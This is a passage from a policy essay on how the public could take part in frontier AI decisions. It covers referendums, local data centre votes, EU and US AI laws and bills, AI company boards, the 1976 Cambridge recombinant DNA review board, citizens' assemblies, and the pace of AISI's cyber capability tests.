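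The Austrian vote also shows that a country can stop a technology after paying for it. Judge Wright feared in the breeder reactor case that money already spent would compel the technology's use, but Austrian voters were willing to write off the entire power station at Zwentendorf. A public vote on releasing a model might therefore still matter after the model has been trained. But Austrians could abandon their plant partly because a reactor that never starts is harmless, whereas a trained model can be stolen or used inside the company even if it is never released.

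Sweden's vote on 23 March 1980 was much less clear. All three options promised to end nuclear power eventually, so the vote could not measure how many people wanted to keep it. Two of the options were almost identical on reactors and differed mainly on public ownership. Together they won 58%, while 38.7% chose to close the reactors within ten years. A politician could cite the result in support of either a slow phase-out or a fast one. The vote was advisory. Parliament set 2010 as the closing date but later dropped it, and six of the country's twelve reactors are still running.

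In 2005, Swiss voters decided a narrower question, approving a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops with 55.7% of the vote. Parliament has extended the ban several times. A vote on AI could similarly propose a fixed-term ban on training runs above a stated size. The Swiss gave up little, because hardly any of their farmers wanted to grow the crops, but Americans would be deciding about one of their largest industries.

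The United States has no procedure for a national referendum. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, lets voters pass state laws directly, but most of the people such a vote would endanger or protect live outside the state.

### Has policy followed opinion?

American policy on AI has followed public opinion only in part. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, which matched what most voters told pollsters they wanted. But that December President Trump ordered the government to challenge state AI laws in court. The executive order of June 2026 let companies decide whether to show the government their models early. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law.

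California shows both the influence of lobbying and its limits. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it regulated models based on their size rather than on how dangerous their use was. A year later Newsom signed the state's current law, which is weaker and mainly requires disclosure.

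In August 2025, technology investors and executives also announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Ordinary voters cannot match that sum. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and, after accounting for the influence of the wealthy and organised interests, found that average Americans had almost no independent influence. Later researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those questions, and that each group got its way on about half of the rest. The two groups may disagree more often about AI, since most of the public distrusts AI companies.

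Replacing politicians with randomly chosen citizens would not get rid of lobbyists. A contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* argues that amateurs may be easier to influence than professional politicians because they know less. They would not need campaign money, though, which is lobbyists' main source of influence over members of Congress.

Legislatures are also slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. ChatGPT appeared midway through the negotiations, so lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of system the original proposal had barely considered. Legislatures usually address this problem by passing a broad law and letting a regulator handle the details, as the FDA does for medicines. A regulator can act in weeks, though its experts may become another of Harold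 Green's closed circles unless ministers and the public can see what they are doing.

Speed would not help if politicians saw no reward for acting. In the November 2026 congressional elections, an American had one House vote to cover prices, immigration, health care and AI. Kreisky's re-election shows how easily such a vote can fail to reflect a majority's view on one technology. Vandamme adds that many voters know little about what their representatives do, and sometimes punish them for droughts and floods. Politicians still avoid breaking rules that nearly everyone supports, so elections probably protect people better against an obviously reckless AI policy than against a complacent one.

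Elections don't directly represent foreigners or people not yet born. Defenders of elected government can reply that Kenya's government can speak for a patient in Nairobi and negotiate a treaty, and that American voters care about their grandchildren. But Kenya has little to offer Washington in return for slowing AI development, and a senator who protects people in 2100 will get no votes from them.

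## Which frontier AI decisions the public could be given a part in

People can influence a decision only if they know who will make it and when. In late 2026, they regularly know both for only one of the six frontier AI decisions, which is where to build a data centre. A developer has to name a place and apply for permits, and then a zoning board or town council votes.

### Data centres

Community opposition stopped 16 American data centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. The figures come from Relae, a climate company. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) also describes Relae's tracker.

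Other trackers use broader definitions. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives Heatmap Pro's count of cancellations for 2025. The remaining figures are from Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, and appear in its *Q1 2026*, Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

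| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 | not given |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

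Data Center Watch's totals include delayed projects, which may still open, so they overstate what opponents have prevented. The drop to 16 in the last row mostly reflects Relae's stricter definition.

Voters have also decided directly whether to restrict data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 41 data centre measures were on local ballots on 3 November 2026, and that restrictions won in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states with such votes rather than ten, and reports that several Ohio measures won over 70% support. Ten Ohio cities and villages wrote their restrictions into their charters, which a council cannot change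 without another vote. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

In July 2026, New York paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, with exceptions for some uses such as medical care. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) calls this the first statewide moratorium. According to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until officials finish an environmental impact statement on the industry's effects on the power grid, water, air and host communities. Governor Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. New Yorkers will be able to comment on a draft, but comments about what AI models might do would fall outside the statement's subjects.

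Other states may follow. Data Center Watch found proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting a ban. By September, some governments were restricting data centres before any developer had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

A local refusal does not always last. Saline Township, Michigan, turned down a $16 billion data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, arguing that the township's zoning unlawfully excluded data centres, and the township settled. Fortune reports that construction began weeks after the refusal.

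The federal government wants data centres built faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to look for ways to exempt large data centres from detailed environmental review. The order also created a presumption that federal funding of less than half a project's cost is too small to trigger a review. The permitting act of December 2026 then limited what courts can do when a review is defective. Both measures concern federal approvals, but most of the recent refusals came from local governments. Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*.

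### What a refused building changes

The voters Trapnell describes worry about water, electricity, land and noise. A local vote represents them well, because they live near the site and not building there prevents the harm. It does much less for someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI. A ban on buildings above 25 megawatts applies equally to a centre that trains frontier models and one that stores hospital records, and a developer refused in one county can train the same model in another.

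So far the numbers mostly support this objection. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that American data centres will need by 2035 according to a forecast cited by Gizmodo. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, rejects the claim that half of the American data centres due in 2026 are late. It acknowledges some serious delays, including an Oracle site now due in 2029, but found other projects on time.

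The objection also assumes that developers can always find another site. If enough states restrict construction, land with a large power supply could become scarce, and developers might have to train smaller models or wait. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for pauses, and Georgia is one of the busiest places for new construction. Developers could still build abroad, though it would take more time and money. Even if restrictions slowed AI development, the length of the delay would depend on the supply of land and electricity rather than on anyone's judgment of whether a particular model was too dangerous to train.

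In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) argues that the protests over buildings and the unease about models are "parallel manifestations of the same underlying governance failure". It criticizes companies for consulting communities without sharing power with them, and recommends community benefit agreements, enforceable contracts in which a developer promises a town such things as environmental protection or local jobs. The diagnosis is plausible, but a town can negotiate such a contract because the developer needs something from it. Patients have nothing comparable to withhold from a company whose model could help attackers break into their hospital.

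### Training and internal use

No law in force in the United States or the European Union gives the public a chance to be heard before a company starts a large training run. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The developer may know this before training starts. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but the Act provides no period for public comment on them. If developers had to file the notice before training, a comment period could begin when the Commission receives it.

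Internal use is harder for the law to cover because a company may never put the model on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could argue that a model helping its own researchers falls within this exception. The exception would seem strange to someone worried about loss of control, because a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it.

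SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state therefore has a regular schedule and a responsible office, which is most of what it would need to hold hearings. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public has no right to read them. The legislature could require the office to publish a redacted version of each summary and take public comments before the next summary is due.

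### Releasing a model

Europeans had some part in writing the general rules for releases. The AI Act's code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups contributed, but most people had no practical way to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also complained that model developers got separate meetings with the drafters.

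The public has no comparable role when a company releases a particular model. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier developers, must accept complaints about a general-purpose model from businesses that build on it, but the Act gives other people no express right to complain to the Office. Approved consumer organisations can sue over breaches that harm consumers collectively, but a hospital patient injured in an AI-assisted attack probably would not count as the AI company's consumer.

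AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three US states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Neither law requires developers to hear from the public before a release or lets private citizens sue over a violation. But the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office inside New York's financial regulator. If that office proposes a rule, state law normally gives the public 60 days to comment. Hospitals could use that time to argue for a broader definition of a reportable incident.

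Export controls, which stopped a release in June 2026, are unusually closed to the public. Congress exempted them from most of the general law that lets people comment on proposed federal rules and challenge agency decisions in court. The Commerce Department therefore did not have to consult anyone outside government before acting against Anthropic's models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would make the government's power over releases clearer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

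| Bill | Who would test models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block a release |

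The bills have changed quickly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills. Targeted News Service reports that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues think this act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to approving models.

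As described, none of the bills gives the public a hearing on a particular model. Unless Congress provided an exemption, general federal law would require a regulator writing binding safety standards to publish a draft, take comments and answer the important ones. People who could show a concrete injury could also challenge the final standards in court. The regulator would normally have no duty to take comments before approving a particular model. The public would therefore have a much better chance of being heard while officials were writing the standards than when they applied them to a finished model.

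This favours the SAFE AI Act, because it relies most heavily on standards set by government. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so some people who never used a model could sue after it harmed them. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after Congress passed it, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

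Campaigners have concentrated on giving government more power. In September 2026 Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking for binding government standards and for independent evaluations before internal and external use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). The signatories called these safeguards a minimum, but they did not ask for a public right to comment or be heard. Adding such a right to the MONITOR Act would be fairly simple, since every release would already have to wait for a decision. Congress could require the regulator to publish the main test results (without details that would help attackers), accept comments for two weeks and explain its decision.

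### Reporting harm after release

People who had no say before a model's release may still be able to influence what happens afterward. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a catastrophic risk or from loss of control of a model. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law gives developers 72 hours.

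California's SB 53 does not require the state to investigate a citizen's report or answer the person who sent it, though the office that receives the reports must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. Americans have a stronger right when they suspect a defect in a car. Anyone can petition the federal road safety regulator to investigate, and the regulator must accept or refuse the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. A similar rule for AI would let a hospital ask a regulator to reconsider a model's release and get an answer it could show to a court or a newspaper.

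Reporting would work best for harms that people can see and trace to a model. A hospital that loses its computers to a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used AI, or which company's AI it was. Translators who lose work to AI can see the harm, but it is not a safety incident under any of these laws.

### Company boards and the people a company affects

The leading AI companies are legally required to consider the public's interests, but the public has almost no power to enforce this. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. For a frontier developer, those people could include nearly everyone alive. Yet under the same law, directors owe them no duty on account of that public benefit,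 and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors fail to balance these interests.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI business, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release. The members of these bodies could refuse a risk that investors would accept. But the trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside OpenAI elects the foundation's board, so neither body represents the public as a parliament does.

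Voters have a slight, indirect influence over OpenAI through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two officials obtained commitments about safety and about the nonprofit's control before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. They can object if OpenAI breaks those commitments, but they have no general power to decide how much risk it may take.

Formal authority may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, and five days later the company agreed to take him back after nearly all its employees had threatened to leave. The board had said Altman was not consistently candid with it, so the dispute was not a clear test of whether directors could stop a dangerous model. Directors who tried to stop one would probably still need support from staff, and perhaps from a government.

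### Who tells the evaluators what is acceptable

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours, according to Landemore and Tang. A day later, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at every AI company. The White House's new AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

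Evaluators with that much access could follow a model during training and internal use, where the public now sees very little. They could report, for example, that it can break into a well-defended network. But someone still has to decide whether to release a model with that ability, and at present the developer usually does. The EU's code of practice also has developers define which risks they will accept, under the AI Office's supervision. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can object only after the change is made.

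Britain dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992 after receiving comments. It proposed that no member of the public should face more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of being killed by a large industrial plant, and treated a yearly chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The regulator still chose the figures, but people who disagreed could see them and knew who was responsible for them.

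An AI regulator could follow the same procedure. Nobody can calculate the yearly chance of losing control of AI the way engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident, so the regulator's limits would have to refer to things evaluators can observe. For example, it could propose that no company release a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided until independent testers have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. The public could comment on the draft, and a citizens' assembly could consider how much protection to demand. Ministers or the legislature would then adopt the limit, and evaluators would report whether a model met it. Setting these limits is probably the frontier AI decision best suited to public preferences, because a regulator can write a limit months before anyone needs to apply it.

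That would require a government to take over a choice that companies now make. Until one does, a company could ask an outside body to set the limits its evaluators use, and promise in writing to follow them. But the company could withdraw that promise when a rival released a stronger model.

### The pace of the whole field

Nobody sets the pace of frontier AI, so a person who wants it to slow down has no decision to comment on. Even employees of leading AI companies had no vote on the pace. This may be why more than 1,300 of them, according to Landemore and Tang, appealed to Washington to back an international slowdown.

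The SAFE AI Act would create such a decision in the United States. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast companies' models gained capabilities or how many resources companies put into development. The office could hold hearings before setting the limits. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which would also give the government some control over how companies use models internally.

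Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to settle the largest question, whether to allow artificial superintelligence, by passing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A ban would give every American voter some indirect influence, but officials would still have to decide which systems it covered, and those decisions would need their own hearings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Congress had scheduled no vote on Sanders's bill or two other AI bills, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

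An American limit would not bind developers in China. The two governments could agree on a shared limit, but they would probably negotiate in private, and the public might not see the terms until both sides had settled them. Congress could hold hearings on the American position before the talks began.

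## Whether ordinary people can judge the risks in time

Public views on a danger limit for frontier AI are useful only if people without technical training can understand the danger, and do so before the limit is out of date. Sceptics doubt both. They point out that some parents refuse vaccines that are far safer than the diseases they prevent, and that many people fear nuclear power more than coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88% of the scientists in a large American association considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. According to *A Proposal for a National Risk*, an older law article, many people become "unduly alarmed" about minimal risks while ignoring much greater ones. People who made the same mistake about AI might demand a ban on a harmless chatbot and overlook a model that can break into hospital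 computer systems.

Defenders of public deliberation answer that such views, like most poll answers, come from people who haven't studied the subject. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* quotes organisers who expect better answers from people who have learned the basics and weighed the trade-offs. Defenders also say that some apparent errors are disagreements about values, since deciding whether to accept a risk is different from estimating how large it is. That is a fair defence of public views on nuclear power but a poor defence of vaccine refusal, because many people who refuse vaccines are wrong about the facts.

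### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to judge a risk that Nobel laureates disagreed about. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. Federal guidelines ranked such laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained their organisms, and Harvard's would be a P3. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, a weekly paper covered the story in June, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings.

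Supporters spoke of a possible cure for cancer, and opponents feared that a new organism would escape and infect the neighbours. Picketers outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", according to Cambridge Day (2026). In the recording published as MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci asks the Harvard delegation to spell out its abbreviations, because most people in the room are laypeople who "don't understand your alphabet". On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports. It also voted to create a review board.

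In the letter that set up the board (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had chosen residents, including a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because he thought it would be extremely hard to find qualified ones who hadn't already taken a side.

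These people were amateurs in DNA research, but some had other expertise. One was a doctor certified in infectious diseases and another was a public health nurse. A third, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group that wanted a much wider ban. Sullivan chose the members himself rather than by lot, so they were probably better prepared than a random sample would have been.

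The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees. Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury does. Its members wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

In January 1977 they recommended letting it go ahead in P3 laboratories under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards. Researchers in those laboratories would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Universities would have to test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check whether any were living in their staff's intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each university's safety committee would include a community member with no ties to the university.

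The council made these proposals law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned any experiment that needed stricter containment and created a permanent oversight committee. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, had complained that the ants in the university's building could not be eradicated, and the ordinance required the premises to be free of insects.

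### Nine members and a seven-month pause

Accounts differ on the size of the board. Sullivan's letter lists nine seats, and Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, gives nine names. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, counted eight members by the time the board reported. The missing member was probably Francis Comunale, the first chairman and the city's health commissioner, since another member, Daniel Hayes, was chairing the board by late September and the ordinance mentions that an acting commissioner reported to the council in January. Cambridge Day puts the number at seven, but neither city document supports that.

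The moratorium lasted seven months, from 7 July 1976 to 7 February 1977. Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* reports that the council voted unanimously in September to add three months. On 5 January it added another 30 days, after Vellucci asked for 90. The Harvard Crimson later also gave a total of seven months, three and then four more, while Cambridge Day says six.

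Science for the People complained at the time that experiments in less secure laboratories were continuing, although some later accounts describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The group wanted those experiments stopped, so it had no reason to invent this. The pause also had little effect on Harvard's work because its new laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, though MIT already had some P3 laboratories that it could have used.

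### How well the board judged

Wald and Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had publicly defended the research against him, both praised the board's work. Since the two disagreed about the research, their shared praise is decent evidence that the board members understood the arguments.

Meselson's one reservation was that he thought the board's rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments. He doubted that any other federally funded site required the weakened bacteria in P3 laboratories. Hayes replied that federal officials might later move some P4 experiments into P3 laboratories, so the board wanted an extra precaution that would burden researchers little. The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study. Its members had therefore chosen among the experts' own proposals rather than trying to outthink the biologists, and had noticed that the official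 classification might change.

Fifty years later, Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to this research anywhere. The board was right to allow it, and some of the extra precautions were probably unnecessary. They also limited research. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that the federal guidelines allowed.

The elected mayor, Vellucci, rather than the lay board, overreacted in the way sceptics would have predicted. He had demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety. On the final evening he proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the board's rules (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). One good decision doesn't show that lay boards usually decide well, and this board had existing federal guidelines to start from. But the case is evidence against the claim that ordinary people who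 look closely at a frightening technology will simply try to stop it.

### Why it worked in Cambridge

The laboratory stood inside the city, and Massachusetts law let cities prevent activities that might injure public health. The council did not have to test that power in 1976, because Harvard and MIT agreed to the moratorium, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports. The state's highest court confirmed in the 1980s that towns could set stricter health rules than the federal government. But councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that if the city stopped scientists working in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. A company with data centres in several states could move its work much more easily.

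The scientists' cooperation mattered as much as the law. The head of Harvard's safety committee welcomed the citizens' board, and the researchers agreed to the September extension. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write rules for private laboratories, thinks many people took this restraint as an admission that the work was dangerous. An AI company might hesitate to pause voluntarily because people could take it the same way.

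A frontier developer would also have more to lose from a pause. Cambridge biologists competed with laboratories elsewhere that carried on working, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert went to Britain to do some of his gene cloning, but a university keeps its students and endowment even if it publishes a discovery late. A frontier developer that stopped for seven months could lose its customers to a rival with a newer model, so it would probably accept only a pause that covered its rivals too.

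The pause let the board finish before Harvard's laboratory opened, while its conditions could still shape the work there. The board also kept its question narrow, declining to rule on the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering and asking only whether P3 research might harm people in the city. For an AI panel, a similarly narrow question would be whether a particular company may train a particular model under specified conditions, rather than whether anyone should build superintelligence.

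### What organisers have asked the public about AI

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI. According to their report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies to a questionnaire. The organisers chose the 40 from the 177 respondents who were willing to attend.

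The members heard from experts and two national politicians, picked five broad issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by people, an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals concerns the training or release of frontier models. Yet the members called AI a "good servant, bad master" in their preamble, and 63% of the people who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

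The members chose their own issues, so the organisers did not rule the subject out. The members may have felt that Switzerland could do little about American training runs. They may also have been influenced by what they heard. The published summary of the opening talk covers the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, but doesn't mention loss of control.

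In an exit survey, members rated the organisers as highly neutral and, on average, said they had come to see AI more favourably. That shift may only reflect what they learned. But the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss university that does AI research, organised the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied the main speaker. One of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. An assembly on frontier risk would need organisers with less at stake.

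Researchers at Stanford use a different method called deliberative polling. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In many of these projects, a control group takes both surveys without joining the discussion, which helps researchers separate the effect of deliberation from that of events in the news. This comparison can't show whether participants changed their minds because they understood more or because the briefing papers favored one side.

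In the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies involved as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses them.

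These sensible, qualified answers suggest that people can weigh convenience against control when a choice affects them as customers. But the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build the agents.

Stanford's other recent projects leave the same gap. In October 2025, 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado discussed that state's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the law regulates predictive algorithms, not generative AI such as chatbots. A later forum was about AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

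Participants in these exercises were never asked whether a company should start a large training run, which test result should stop a release, what chance of losing control of AI would be acceptable, or whether developers may use unreleased models to do AI research. Until someone asks a representative group such questions, the best evidence on how ordinary people handle a disputed catastrophic risk will come from other technologies.

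### Eight months of cyber tests

The Cambridge board originally had two months to report and took about twice that, while the moratorium lasted seven. Over a similar period in 2026, the results of AISI's tests changed completely. The first row below comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

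| Month in 2026 | Model | Simulated target | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---:|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network | 3 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | The same newer version | Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to complete | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls | 12 of 12 |

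AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. None of these simulations had staff actively defending the network, so a real company might be harder to attack.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 2.8 times during a seven-month pause, the length of Cambridge's. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast or a law.

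If a panel had begun work in April, a different kind of danger would have emerged by the time it reported. Organisers can shorten the process, and the Swiss members met for only four days. But recruitment, briefing papers and the final report take longer than the meetings, and the Swiss report appeared about three months after the assembly. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, in which the Collective Intelligence Project announced that it had joined the Stanford forum, concedes that "decisions are de facto being made" while people debate how much autonomy agents should have.

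Specialists are also struggling to keep up. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy, a cyber range AISI spent five months building, cost only about $50. In May, the newest models were already completing nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set, so the set could no longer measure their limits well.

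Some public recommendations survive this much better than others. The Swiss members' request for a task force against cybercrime was still good advice a year later and had become more urgent. By contrast, a limit tied to The Last Ones would have covered models from two companies by May, perhaps before the panel that wrote it had finished its report.

### Limits beforehand, review afterwards

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes dividing the work based on this difference. An assembly would decide in advance what risk is acceptable, set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and review conduct afterwards. Specialists would diagnose the incident, and officials would choose the response.

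The argument for leaving emergencies to officials is strong. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. A hospital can't wait four months for a panel to agree. But an assembly could usefully have set some rules before the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. For example, it might have let officials suspend a model for 14 days on their own authority, then required them to publish their reasons or let the model return.

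Values and technical judgement are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. The Cambridge board's most disputed rule, on weakened bacteria, was technical, but the members adopted it because they didn't want the city's safety to depend on a federal classification that might change. Science for the People thought the classification rested on a subjective distinction between "lower" and "higher" organisms. An AI evaluator similarly has to decide how many failed attacks are enough to call a model's safeguards sound, which is partly a judgement about how cautious to be. Experts will make such choices alone if laypeople never see them.

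A workable version would let the assembly question the specialists about how they turned its limit into a test. Suppose the members decide that hospitals must have time to repair their systems before a company releases a model that can break into them. Specialists would propose a number of days and a way to measure the model's ability to break in, and the members could send the proposal back if it did not serve that purpose. The specialists could replace the test when a new model made it useless, without reopening the decision about hospitals.

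Somebody would also have to maintain the limits. By 1979 the committee overseeing Cambridge's DNA rules had lost too many members to function, and the city had accidentally repealed the rules a year earlier. Officials revived both only when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked in 1980 to open a laboratory. The city brought back the original review board, whose members asked the company whether waste might leak from century-old wooden sewer pipes into people's basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste first. In April 1981 the council passed revised rules with a separate process for large-scale production, which the 1977 rules were not written to cover. AI limits would need similar revisions, which is a good reason to keep a panel in place between decisions.

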